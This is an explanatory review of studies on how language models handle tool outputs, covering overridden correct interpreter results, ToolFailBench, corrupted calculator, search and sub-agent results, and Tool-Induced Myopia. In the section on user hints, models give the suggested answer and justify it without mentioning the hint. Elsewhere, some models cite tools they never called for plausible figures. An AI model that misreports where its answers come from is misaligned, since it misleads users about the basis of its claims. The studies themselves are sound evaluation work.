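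Rejecting an output does no harm if the output is wrong, so Xu and colleagues also had the labelling model judge whether the code had returned a correct result in solutions with a wrong final answer. They call a case "Tool Ignored" if the code's result was correct but the final answer was wrong. They counted these cases on four problem sets, from the school-level GSM8K to the olympiad-level OlympiadBench. "Tool Ignored" cases made up at least 15% of the errors in all 16 combinations of model and problem set.

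Suppose a model's reasoning conflicts with the tool's output in half of its wrong answers, and the model keeps its own reasoning in 60% of those cases. Then it rejects the output in 30% of its wrong answers. If 15% of its wrong answers are "Tool Ignored" cases, the rejected output was correct about half the time. In the remaining rejections, the program was also wrong, so following it would still have produced a wrong answer.

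Looking only at wrong answers can also make a model seem to override programs more often than it does. Suppose a model's own answer conflicts with a program's output in 100 cases, and the program is right in 80 of them. The model follows the program in 70 of those 80 and overrides it in 10. In the 20 cases where the program is wrong, the model follows it 5 times and keeps its own answer 15 times, and that answer is right in 10 of the 15. The model has then given 20 wrong answers, and in 15 of them it kept its own answer. Someone who read only the wrong answers would conclude that the model overrides the program in three-quarters of conflicts, although it did so in only 25 of the 100.

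### The parabola and the polygon

One of the printed solutions is for a problem that asks for $a^2$, where $a$ is the smallest distance from the origin to a point on the curve $y = \frac{1}{2}x^2 - 9$.

By Pythagoras, a point on the curve has a squared distance from the origin of $D^2 = x^2 + y^2$. Writing $u$ for $x^2$ gives

$$D^2 = u + \left(\frac{u}{2} - 9\right)^2 = \frac{u^2}{4} - 8u + 81 = \frac{1}{4}(u - 16)^2 + 17$$

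The squared bracket can't be negative, so the smallest possible value is 17, which occurs at $u = 16$. The nearest points are therefore (4, −1) and (−4, −1).

The model first worked by hand and got 18. It then said it would verify this with Python and wrote a program using SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The interpreter returned 17.0000000000000. The model redid the steps by hand, got 18 again, wrote that "the manual calculation was correct after all", and gave 18 as its final answer.

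The model could have refuted the supposed minimum of 18 by checking a single point. The point (4, −1) lies on the curve, and its squared distance from the origin is 16 + 1 = 17. The model could also have inspected its program or printed the point at which the minimum occurs. Instead, it repeated the calculation with the method that had just failed.

This model responded to the mismatch and then overrode the program's result, 17, so it did not overlook the result, despite the label "Tool Ignored". The label covers both overlooked and overridden results, so the 15% figure does not separate the models that overlooked a result from those that overrode one.

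Another printed solution is for a problem in which all but one of the interior angles of a convex polygon add up to 1070°, and the task is to find the number of sides. The interior angles of a polygon with $n$ sides add up to $180(n - 2)$ degrees. The missing angle is between 0° and 180°, so the total must be between 1070° and 1250°. The only multiple of 180 in that range is 1080, so $n = 8$ and the missing angle is 10°.

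The model's program tried each possible number of sides and correctly returned 8. The model then wrote that there seemed to be an error in "the initial reasoning or the code logic", rechecked the problem and answered 12. Shortly before that answer, it noted that 10° lies in the permitted range and called the value valid. But 10° is the missing angle of the eight-sided polygon, so it confirms the program's answer. With 12 sides, the angles would add up to 1800° and the missing one would be 730°, which is impossible.

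### How far to trust the labels

These two transcripts leave little doubt that models sometimes override correct results. The estimate of how often they do so depends on labels assigned by a language model that Xu and colleagues do not name. They also do not report comparing the labels with human judgement. Their instructions told the model to give only a single digit for each solution, without an explanation that readers could check.

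The instructions for finding "Tool Ignored" cases covered only whether the code's output was correct, not whether the model had rejected it. A solution whose final answer was marked wrong could therefore receive this label if the model overrode the result, copied it wrongly, or gave the right answer in a form that the automatic grader didn't accept. As noted earlier, it could also receive the label if the correct output was only an intermediate step. All of these cases would raise the figure.

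A single label for a whole solution also cannot record how the model chooses between conflicting outputs, such as when the first program prints 17 and a later, faulty one prints 18. The labelling model was given the reference answer, which helps it recognise a correct output but might have biased it towards calling a model stubborn whenever the output was right and the final answer was wrong.

So 15% is best taken as an estimate for these four models, which share a parent and a size and may well share habits.

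### ToolFailBench

Soni presented a benchmark at a conference workshop in July 2026. He wrote the tool results himself, which leaves little doubt about whether a result was correct. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In 750 of them the model needs a tool, and the simulated tool returns a value that contradicts what a model might plausibly have learned in training. For example, the tool returns a share price of $247.83 when the price in a model's training data may be about $180, so a model that calls the tool and still answers $180 has ignored the result.

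The other 250 tasks are controls. They provide the same tools, but the model should explain something directly, such as how a valuation method works. These tasks show whether a model calls tools even when it doesn't need them.

The finance prompt calls the tool's output "ground truth" and requires models to report it even when it contradicts what they remember from training. A model may remark that a value looks odd, but only after reporting it. A model that ignores a result in this benchmark is therefore also disobeying the developer, and models might ignore results more often under a neutral prompt.

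Soni ran 22 models and included 19 in the main comparison. For 17 of these, the result-ignore rate was between 0.7% and 5.5%. The other two were Llama-3.1-70B, at 11.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B, at 30.4%. Most models failed far more often by not calling the tool. Grok-4.3, which had the best overall score, skipped the tool on 11.8% of tasks and ignored its result on 1.7%.

Size explains only part of the difference. Llama-3.1-70B ignored results much less often than Llama-3.1-8B, but Qwen2.5-7B's rate of 5.1% was lower than that of Llama-3.1-70B, which is ten times its size. On the controls, Llama-3.1-8B called a tool 98.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 77.7%, while no other model exceeded 1.7%. Soni attributes these unnecessary calls to the model family and its training.

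The majority vote described earlier combined the labels of the rule-based program and two language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7. Soni gave the models different instructions to make shared mistakes less likely. One worked through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and the other had to identify the relevant evidence before choosing a label. When all three labels differed, which happened in about 1.5% of judgements, Soni used the program's label.

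The three raters agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.69 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.53 for ignored results, partly because such scales give low values for rare labels. Differences of a percentage point or two between models are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

The label is also broader than the share-price example suggests. The judges' instructions count empty and generic answers as ignored results, so a model that received $247.83 and replied with a vague remark about market conditions would be grouped with one that answered $180. The yes-or-no sequence checks for invented details before ignored results, so an answer with both faults would probably count as an invention in that judge's vote.

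Models ignored results most often in finance, where the median rate across the 17 models other than Llama was 12.2%, compared with 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that remembered prices and valuations compete with the values the tools return. But these medians come only from a rule-based program that looks for the expected value in the answer, and it may miss large sums of money written in a different format. The raters also agreed least in finance. Formatting may therefore explain some of the higher rate.

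### Putting the two percentages on the same footing

Soni reports a share of all tasks that need a tool, and Xu and colleagues a share of wrong answers. Soni's figures contain enough detail to calculate the share of failures as well, where a failure is any skipped call, ignored result or invented detail:

| Model | Ignored results, share of all 750 tasks | Share of tasks with a valid call | Share of failures |
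|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.4% | 5.2% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1% | 7.1% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 5.5% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.2% | 14.7% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 38.3% | 58% |

Qwen2.5-7B is the most interesting row because it comes from the same family as the four maths models and is the same size. It ignored results on 5.1% of tasks, and these cases make up 15% of its failures, which is the lower limit that Xu and colleagues found. The match is partly luck, since the tasks differ so much, but it shows that about 5% of tasks and about 15% of failures can describe the same behaviour.

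The share of wrong answers that came with a correct tool result can also be converted into a share of all questions. ToRL-7B solved 82.2% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style questions, so 17.8% of its answers were wrong. If 15% of those wrong answers came with a correct result, the model had a correct result but still answered wrongly on about 2.7% of all questions. The same 15% works out to 7.5% of questions on OlympiadBench, where the model solved 49.9%, and 10% on Minerva Math, where it solved 33.5%. These are minimum figures because 15% was the lowest share in the audit.

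Real differences remain after this adjustment. A model that looks up a share price can at most compare the result with a remembered number, which Soni's instructions tell it not to use. In maths, the model has already written out reasoning for its own answer, and the program it wrote to check that answer might contain a mistake. Overriding is therefore probably more common in maths, but these two studies can't establish that because they also differ in models, prompts and labelling.

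### Code as a check on a finished answer

It seems odd for a model to run a program and then disregard its output, but less so if the model already had an answer and was using the program to check it, as in the parabola problem.

Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found signs that this is common. They measured how much open models wrote at each step of a task, using three sets of maths problems, two of them from difficult competitions, and two sets of questions that involve web search. Most models wrote their longest passage before the first tool call, except on simple factual questions. Su and colleagues attribute this largely to "confirmatory tool usage", in which models work out an answer and then run a tool to verify it. Lin and Xu likewise saw models use the interpreter for verification.

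The developer may even ask the model to use its tool for verification. The prompt for DemyAgent-4B, a model that Xu and colleagues used in later experiments, mentions that the tool can help verify a result before the final answer.

When a program's output disagrees with the model's own derivation, the model has two candidate answers. In the parabola transcript, a long derivation supports 18 and a single line of output supports 17. The model predicts each new word from all of this text, so if it redoes the calculation by hand, it is likely to follow the old derivation and repeat its mistake. The second calculation then looks like independent confirmation, although it is closer to a copy of the first. This explanation fits the transcript well, but nobody has tested it there, for instance by deleting the first derivation and letting the model continue from the program's output.

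Strong models may call tools whose results they hardly need. *TOOLMATH* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned the steps of worked maths solutions into small Python tools and gave models the tools that fitted each problem. Claude-4.6 called at least one on 65.6% of problems and answered 98.4% correctly. When given tools from other problems instead, it called them on only 15.2% of problems, but its accuracy barely fell, to 97.8%. The paper did not measure whether Claude-4.6 ignored any correct results. Its accuracy would not have shown this, because it could evidently solve almost all the problems without the right tools, so ignoring a correct result would seldom have led to a wrong answer. GPT-5 called a tool on just 3.9% of problems, so it rarely had a result to ignore.

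### Reasoning after the result

A model can also misapply a correct result, or attach it to the wrong quantity, in the text it writes afterward. SimpleTIR-7B wrote an average of about 2,800 tokens per problem in Xu and colleagues' tests, and a printed number takes up only a handful. Each step the model writes after receiving the number is another chance to make such a mistake. The polygon solution looks like an example, since the model went wrong only after the interpreter had returned 8.

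Su and colleagues compared successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same sets of problems. The unsuccessful attempts used more computation, even among problems of similar difficulty. When the researchers read through the attempts, they found that tool calls in the unsuccessful ones often returned unhelpful results, and that the model then took extra steps to try to reconcile or reinterpret earlier outputs.

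This does not establish that long reasoning causes models to lose results. Reasoning will also run longer when it is already confused or has just run into a conflict. Su and colleagues describe the link as a correlation. Their observation also concerns outputs that were often useless, whereas the interpreter's 17 was exactly the result needed.

Tasks with many dependent calls have a similar problem, because the model must carry each result correctly into the next call. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B fell sharply as the number of calls increased, while that of Claude-4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Pro remained much steadier. Harder problems need more calls, which must explain part of the decline. Besides poor use of a returned value, Choi and colleagues also list bad planning, the wrong choice of tool and wrong inputs as kinds of failure.

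An experimenter could test whether a model disregards a tool's result from the start or abandons it during later reasoning by stopping the model immediately after the result and asking for its answer. Suppose the tool returns 17, but the model gives 18 after three more paragraphs. If the model gives 17 when stopped early, the later reasoning changed its answer, whereas if it already gives 18, it disregarded the result from the start.

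### Suspicion of the program, and competing memories

The model wrote the program itself and may have made a mistake, so there is some reason to doubt the output. The polygon model was reasonable to mention a possible error in "the code logic", but it followed this up badly. Testing 8 in the original problem would have been a useful check, and it takes one line: 180 × 6 − 1070 = 10, a permissible angle.

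SimpleTIR-7B's prompt encourages this suspicion by leaving it to the model whether to believe the code's result. But the prompts of the other three audited models contain no such permission, and "Tool Ignored" cases made up at least 15% of their errors too, so the wording may add to the problem but can't be the only cause. The randomness in how models usually choose words can't be the only cause either, because Xu and colleagues list settings for ToRL-7B and VerlTool-7B that make them choose the most probable word every time.

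Xu and colleagues believe that models have some ability to tell when their code is sound but do not use it, so they built a method that measures a model's confidence in its code and prompts the model either to trust the result or to think again.

In Soni's benchmark, the more obvious explanation for the ignored results is that models preferred values they remembered, although the benchmark cannot confirm this. Doubts about code cannot explain these cases, because the models only filled in a request, such as a company's ticker symbol, and the prompt described the tool as reliable. The two Llama models called a tool on nearly every question, including those that needed none, so they may also have learned to make calls without learning as thoroughly what to do with the results. This is a guess, since it rests on only two models from a single family.

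Soni left two models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, out of the main comparison. Neither made a valid call on the tasks that required one, though a technical fault may have contributed to mistral-7b's failures. Some of their answers still named a tool as the source and gave plausible figures.

### When the user suggests an answer

The competing answer can also come from the user. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a hint such as "I think the answer is A" could lead models to choose A and justify it convincingly without mentioning the hint. A later experiment tested whether writing code would protect GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, from this effect. When the hint was wrong, the experimenters expected the model to do one of three things: write a faulty program that produced the suggested answer, write a correct program but disregard its output, or write a correct program and accept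 its output.

GPT-4o answered 500 multiple-choice maths questions with and without a hint. When it reasoned in words, the hint lowered its accuracy from 88.2% to 83%. When it wrote and ran Python, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 90.7%. Code made the model more accurate, but the hint lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points either way.

When GPT-4o gave in to the hint, it had usually written a correct or nearly correct program and then misread the output. One question asked for the probability that a random group of four students from a class of 28 includes at least two of the top three geography students. There are 20,475 possible groups. Of these, 900 contain exactly two of the three and 25 contain all three, so the probability is

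$$\frac{925}{20475} = \frac{37}{819} \approx 0.0452$$

GPT-4o's program printed about 0.0452. The answer options were fractions, and the model converted the decimal into 51/3448, the option that the user had suggested. That fraction is about 0.0148, less than a third of the printed value. As with Chen and colleagues' question about train times, the answer required another step after the tool result, and that step let the model change the answer while appearing to use the result.

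Less often, the program itself contained an error that produced the hinted answer. Another question involved three red and three blue lamps in a random row, with three of the six switched on at random. The task was to find the probability that the leftmost lamp and the leftmost lit lamp are both red. If the leftmost lamp is lit, which happens half the time, both conditions concern the same lamp, and the probability is 1/2. If it is unlit, two different lamps must be red, and the probability is 1/2 × 2/5 = 1/5. The correct answer is the average of the two cases, 7/20. GPT-4o's program treated the two conditions as independent and returned 0.5, the suggested answer.

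A direct read-out would have prevented only the first of these two errors, because software would have compared 0.0452 with the options and chosen 37/819. The second error was in the program itself, so a read-out would have reported the same wrong answer.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. The experimenters did not count how often each kind of error occurred, and several generations of models have followed GPT-4o. The drop was also much smaller than the largest that Turpin and colleagues measured, 36 points. Newer models may not be the reason, since the older GPT-3.5-turbo fell only about five points on the same maths questions, from 55% to 50%.

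## Wrong results that models adopt

Language models adopt wrong tool results, even though they sometimes reject correct ones. When Yang and colleagues corrupted the results of three tools, 14 models included the false content in one-third to two-thirds of their answers, depending on the tool. They did this even on many questions they could answer correctly without help.

### A broken calculator

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, ran an early version of this test. They generated 300 equations, each with three random whole numbers and two operations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and gave them to five models of the time. The models did not call a calculator. The prompt already contained a calculator's output, which was wrong in one of three ways. For (2 + 3) × 5, where the right answer is 25, the output might be:

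- 21, with one digit replaced;
- 205, with an extra digit that changes the size of the number;
- −25, with the sign reversed.

| Model | Best score without a calculator | Correct calculator | Broken calculator | Broken calculator with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3% | 98.7% | 22.7% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 89.7% | 97.7% | 76.0% | 82% |
| Command-R | 63.3% | 86.3% | 16.0% | 14% |
| Command-R+ | 77.3% | 93.7% | 56.7% | 76% |
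| Gemini-1.5 | 90.3% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90% |

All five models did worse with the broken calculator than at their best without a calculator. Sun and colleagues report Command-R's 47-point fall as the largest, but in their table GPT-3.5 fell by 63. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the best unaided scores came from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, in most cases with worked examples. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it scored 64.0%, less than it did with the broken calculator.

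A disclaimer that began "The tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked the model to verify the output raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 30 points. GPT-3.5 could evidently do many of the calculations itself but hadn't been checking the tool's output. Command-R, the weakest model at arithmetic, did not improve.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, with 300 correct outputs mixed in among the wrong ones. GPT-3.5 judged 79% of these outputs correctly, against 50% for guessing, so it was better at judging outputs than at correcting wrong ones. Rejections depended much more on how many characters had changed than on the numerical size of the error. All the models were much less likely to reject a wrong output when the answer was above a million.

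These models are several generations old, and a number pasted into a prompt is not quite the same as a tool result. In experiments that Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, newer models called the tools themselves.

### Three tools and 14 models

For each tool, Yang and colleagues started with an ordinary result and changed only the part that mattered for the answer.

The search test used 418 factual questions. The models chose their own search terms and could search repeatedly. Another language model then rewrote the search results to support a false answer, usually one that had once been true or was easy to confuse with the truth. For a question about the German chancellor, the false answer was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor.

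In the second test, the tool was a sub-agent, a separate language model to which the main model can hand part of a job. The main model had to summarise three named documents that it never saw. The sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of each, with one headline claim replaced by a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described the design as using convolution instead of attention.

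The code interpreter test consisted of 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each for addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. The averages across the 14 models were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code interpreter | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

In the search test, models adopted 76.6% of the false answers on facts that change quickly, compared with 59.7% on facts that never change. Even on questions they could answer correctly without search, they switched to the false answer more than half the time for both kinds of fact. Without search, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading corrupted results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space but never went into orbit.

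The sub-agent figures probably make the models look more sceptical than they were, because a summary that leaves a claim out counts as not adopting it. When the sub-agent's summaries were correct, six of the models passed on the true headline claim only 68.1% of the time. The same six passed on the false claim 39.0% of the time, so much of the apparent resistance may be omission. These labels are also less certain. Three people checked 155 of the summaries, and all three chose different labels for 29 of them.

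### Scaling every printed number

In the interpreter test, the software scaled every printed number by the factor $r$ introduced earlier. If the correct output is 25 and the error is 10%, then $r = 1.1$ and the model receives one of four values:

$$25 \times 1.1 = 27.5, \qquad 25 \div 1.1 \approx 22.7, \qquad -27.5, \qquad -22.7$$

Each of the four variants applied to a quarter of the problems. At the milder level of corruption, about half of the errors were smaller than 10%. At the severe level, errors ranged from 101% to 10,000%. A typical severe error, about 1,000%, turns 25 into roughly 276 or 2.3.

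The software scaled whatever the program printed by the same factor on every call for a given problem. A model would therefore get 27.5 again if it reran its program or wrote a completely different one for the same calculation. Repeating the calculation in the interpreter, the obvious way to check it, could only confirm the error. Nearly every model made more calls when the interpreter was corrupted.

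The other two tools were just as consistent. The sub-agent returned the same text when asked about the same document again. New searches led to the same false answer because the rewriting also removed the known forms of the correct answer.

A model could still have detected the interpreter's scaling. Running `print(1)` would have returned 1.1, or one of the other three variants. Multiplying 5 by 5 and dividing by 5 would have printed 5.5. A comparison such as `print(5 * 5 == 25)` would have printed True, because that output contains no number to scale. A model could also have done the calculation itself. These checks work because they compare the output with an expected result, whereas running the same calculation twice tests only whether the tool is consistent.

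The adoption rates therefore apply best to tools with a persistent fault, such as a currency converter that uses an old exchange rate. If a tool returns a wrong value only once, a second call would reveal the discrepancy, and models might adopt the wrong value less often.

### Differences between models

With the milder corruption, adoption of interpreter results ranged from 4.9% to 60.4%:

| Model | Arithmetic correct without the tool | Adoption, interpreter | Displacement, interpreter | Adoption, search |
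|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 14.9% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 34.0% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 59.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% | 83.4% |

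Muse-Glimmer-30B and GPT-5.4-nano are almost equally good at arithmetic, but GPT-5.4-nano adopted corrupted results about 12 times as often. A model that can do a sum may still adopt a wrong result if it doesn't work out the sum itself, or if it does and then discards its answer. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted two-thirds of the false search answers, so it wasn't sceptical of tools in general.

Larger models usually adopted fewer wrong results than smaller ones from the same family. With the interpreter, however, GPT-OSS-120B's rate was slightly higher than GPT-OSS-20B's 54.6%.

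The two Qwen models also have thinking versions, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Thinking lowered adoption of the interpreter's wrong results from 52.2% to 39.4% for Qwen3-30B and from 37.9% to 19.2% for Qwen3-235B. It also lowered adoption with the other two tools. The thinking versions are much better at arithmetic without a tool, which probably explains part of the improvement with the interpreter. Thinking didn't help Qwen3-30B with severe errors, where its adoption rate rose from 26.8% to 30.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

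Most of the 14 models are small or inexpensive, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four models they describe as frontier models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 adopted the false answer in 52.0% and 49.2% of the runs in which they received it. The other two were Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.6, whose adoption rates appear above. When the four models had answered a question correctly without searching, the false result displaced their answer 33% to 40% of the time. The average for the 14 models was higher, at 56.4%, but each frontier estimate comes from a small number of questions, and the error range for Claude Sonnet 5 is 14% to 55%. This check covered only search, so it doesn't show how the four models would treat a corrupted interpreter.

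### Which errors models catch

When the interpreter's results were severely wrong, by at least a factor of two, average adoption fell from 35.5% to 24.5%. The drop was steep for some models, such as Gemini-3.7-flash, which went from 8.3% to 0.7%. Adoption barely changed for others, and GPT-5.4-nano still adopted 54.7% of the severely wrong results.

The type of calculation made at least as much difference as the size of the error. Models adopted 13.0% of corrupted sums at the milder level and 57.1% of corrupted logarithms, counting results with kept and reversed signs together. One problem is to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, the power to which 2.5 must be raised to give 637.1. Since $2.5^7$ is about 610, the answer is slightly above 7, at about 7.05. A 10% error could turn it into 7.75, which is the logarithm of a number near 1,200. A model can rule this out with a few multiplications,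 but 7.75 doesn't look wrong at first sight. GPT-OSS-120B adopted every corrupted logarithm, including those with the wrong sign.

With powers, however, a reversed sign makes the error obvious, because a power of a positive number can't be negative. The software reversed the sign in about half of the problems, and 11 of the 14 models adopted between 45% and 59% of the corrupted powers. That is roughly what we would expect if these models rejected the negative values and accepted nearly all the others.

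For search, Yang and colleagues tried two more kinds of false answer. Models adopted invented answers, such as a chancellor named Teslan Fengrave, in 36.9% of runs, and real but unrelated answers, taken from other questions, in 12.6%. Many of the unrelated answers were of the wrong type, such as "11" for the chancellor's name. An invented name at least fits the question, and a model may assume that it belongs to someone who became known after its training.

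### Longer tasks

Yang and colleagues then moved to tasks that they consider closer to practical use, with fewer models:

- On questions that require several linked facts from web searches, the adoption rate was 58.9% and the displacement rate 47.3%.
- On multiple-choice questions about long texts, with a sub-agent that reads the text and reports back, the rates were 94.7% and 91.9%.
- On arithmetic word problems with a code interpreter, they were 21.5% and 21.4%.

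The second pair of figures is less alarming than it looks because the sub-agent's report was the only information the model had about the text, apart from anything it remembered from training, so the model had little reason to choose another option. The displacement rate is also less meaningful here. Each question had four options, and without the report the models were right only 40.3% of the time. A model guessing at random would be right in at least two of three attempts on about 16% of questions, which would then count as questions it can answer alone.

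Models adopted fewer wrong results on the word problems, which are a better test than bare calculations. These problems come from the version of GSM8K with large numbers that Gao and colleagues made for PAL. Yang and colleagues never reversed the sign of a result in the word problems, so the fair comparison is with bare calculations in which the sign also stayed the same. GPT-5.4-nano adopted 77.1% of the wrong results on those calculations and 27.8% on the word problems, while Gemma-4-12B adopted 40.7% and 1.7%. The story in a word problem may help models notice errors, though the experiment did not test this. For example, if a bakery has 391 rolls left and the software multiplies this by 1.063, the model reads 415.6 rolls, and the fraction of a roll is a reason to check the result.

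Wrong results lowered accuracy more when a task needed two tools. In one set of 54 tasks, the model had to find a literary fact, look up a value for it in a table and use that value in a calculation. With correct results, six models solved over 98% of these tasks. When both tools returned corrupted results, accuracy fell to 26.2% with a sub-agent and an interpreter, and to 19.8% with search and an interpreter. Models adopted the wrong results from each tool at rates between 49% and 63%, similar to those in the simpler tests, but they had to avoid both errors to get the right answer.

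### The same wrong number from a user

The most surprising result comes from a comparison of different ways to deliver the same false content. Six models received it through a tool call, as information from the user, or under the heading "Context:", a common layout for retrieved documents. Their mean adoption rates were:

| Delivered by | Search | Sub-agent | Code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
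| User | 77.4% | 36.7% | 1.8% |
| "Context:" heading | 82.7% | 37.4% | 3.8% |

Whether a wrong result came from the tool or the user made a large difference for arithmetic. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8% of the wrong numbers from the interpreter and none of those from the user. For search and the sub-agent, wrong results from the user were about as persuasive as those from the tool.

Yang and colleagues caution that the conditions also differed in "tool access and interaction structure", so the results don't necessarily show that models trust interpreters and distrust people. In the tool condition, the model wrote a program, waited for the output and could call the interpreter again. Its instructions also told it to use the tool. When the user supplied the number, the model had no interpreter. In the search comparison, the user and context versions used the instructions written for runs without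 a tool. If the arithmetic comparison did the same, those instructions told the model to solve the problem itself, which is close to telling it not to rely on the number it was given.

The models seem to have benefited from the user's correct numbers while rejecting nearly all the wrong ones. When the user supplied a correct number, their accuracy was near 97%, only about three points lower than when the interpreter supplied it. The same six models averaged about 86% without any number.

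One explanation is that a model without an interpreter does the sum itself and compares its answer with the user's number. It may find a slip in its own working if the two are close, but it keeps its own answer if they are far apart. A model that goes straight to the interpreter may have no answer of its own to compare. This would also explain why the source mattered so little for search, where a model can't work out who the chancellor is, and it fits the parabola problem, in which the model kept the answer it had already worked out by hand.

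An experiment could test this by having the model write its own answer before running any code. If adoption then fell to a few per cent, the cause would be that the models hadn't calculated an answer themselves. If it stayed near 40%, the models would be giving the interpreter's output more weight than their own arithmetic. In the older experiment by Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 copied most of the wrong numbers even though the calculator's output was just part of the prompt, so at least for that model, adoption didn't require a real tool call.

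### Correct results in place of an argument

Relying on a tool can also weaken an answer when the tool's result is correct. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) describes "Tool-Induced Myopia", in which access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. Typically, the model tries many cases with code and treats the results as a proof. Using code for an exact calculation within a complete argument doesn't count as Tool-Induced Myopia.

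In one of their examples, the task is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini-2.5-Flash used algebra to find 6 to 11, which works because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then wrote a script "to ensure there are no other solutions", and the script also returned 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. All three sets are correct, but listing them doesn't explain why no set of larger integers works.

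A short argument closes the gap. If the smallest number is $n$, the largest possible product of a pair is $(n+4)(n+5)$. The smallest possible sum of two products is $n(n+3) + (n+1)(n+2)$. A solution therefore requires

$$2n^2 + 6n + 2 \le n^2 + 9n + 20, \quad \text{or} \quad (n-6)(n+3) \le 0$$

so $n$ is at most 6. With that bound, checking the six remaining cases by computer is a complete proof.

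Fatahi Bayat and colleagues assembled PyMath, 1,679 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not sufficient. They gave 1,000 of them to seven models, with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.6% to 43.3%, and o4-mini gained the most, at 19.3 points. They then compared the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. A judge model, GPT-5, preferred the version without the interpreter 52.4% of the time on average. Solutions written with the interpreter also left out slightly more of the steps in the reference solutions, 48.8% against 45.9%. On problems that a model solved both with and without the interpreter, logical errors were more common with it for all seven models, by 0.1 to 6.1 points.

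Some models differed from the average. For o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most, the judge preferred the solutions written with the interpreter. Claude Opus 4 used it on 99.8% of the problems, and its interpreter solutions won 58.6% of the comparisons. However, a separate model that checks individual steps rated those solutions at 57.8%, against 77.9% for the ones written without the interpreter. Interpreter solutions did worst with the judge for GPT-4.1-mini, whose solutions without the interpreter won about 41.5% more often. But GPT-4.1-mini called the interpreter on only 16.4% of the problems, so many of its weaker solutions probably contained no tool result.

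For most models, the reasoning also got worse as the number of tool calls increased, but this could be because harder problems tend to need more calls. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues themselves read the ten most suspicious solutions from each model, 70 in total, and found Tool-Induced Myopia in 54.3% of them. Because of how the solutions were chosen, this figure is a poor estimate of how common the fault is overall.

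Tool-Induced Myopia is a different fault from too much deference. In the example with six integers, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right to base its final answer on the script's list, which was correct. Its mistake was to treat the list as enough to establish a claim about all integers, which also needs an argument because the script's output is evidence only about the cases it tried. If the model had deferred less and dropped the script's two extra sets, its answer would have been wrong and its argument no better.

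The two faults may still have a common cause. A model that uses a program instead of working through a problem has no argument to show the reader and nothing to check the program's output against. Corrupting the interpreter's results on PyMath would test this. If they do share a cause, the solutions with the least reasoning should adopt the corrupted numbers most often.

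## Retrieved documents against remembered facts

A search engine may return false or outdated text even when it works perfectly, whereas anyone can check a code interpreter's output by repeating the calculation. In experiments from 2021, models often gave the answer they remembered even when a passage they were shown contradicted it. Later models mostly follow the passage, often even when it is wrong and they would have answered correctly without it. Their choice also depends on how the passage is written, which other documents come with it, and any instructions in the prompt about what to trust.

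### How a retrieved document differs from a computed result

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's website. But the article was out of date, because Enrique Lores had become CEO on 1 March.

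If code returns the wrong product for 37 × 43, the code or the interpreter is faulty. In the PayPal case, the search tool had no such fault: it found a relevant page on the company's own site, and the page was presumably correct when PayPal published it. A document contains claims that someone made at a particular time, so a model has to consider who made them and when.

Search can also return documents that contradict each other. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict: between a document and the model's memory, between documents, and within the model's memory. The third kind shows up when a model gives different answers to reworded versions of the same question.

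A document and the model's memory may also have the same origin. If Luna was trained on the PayPal article, its memory and the search result would both give Chriss, and the two together would be no more reliable than the article alone.

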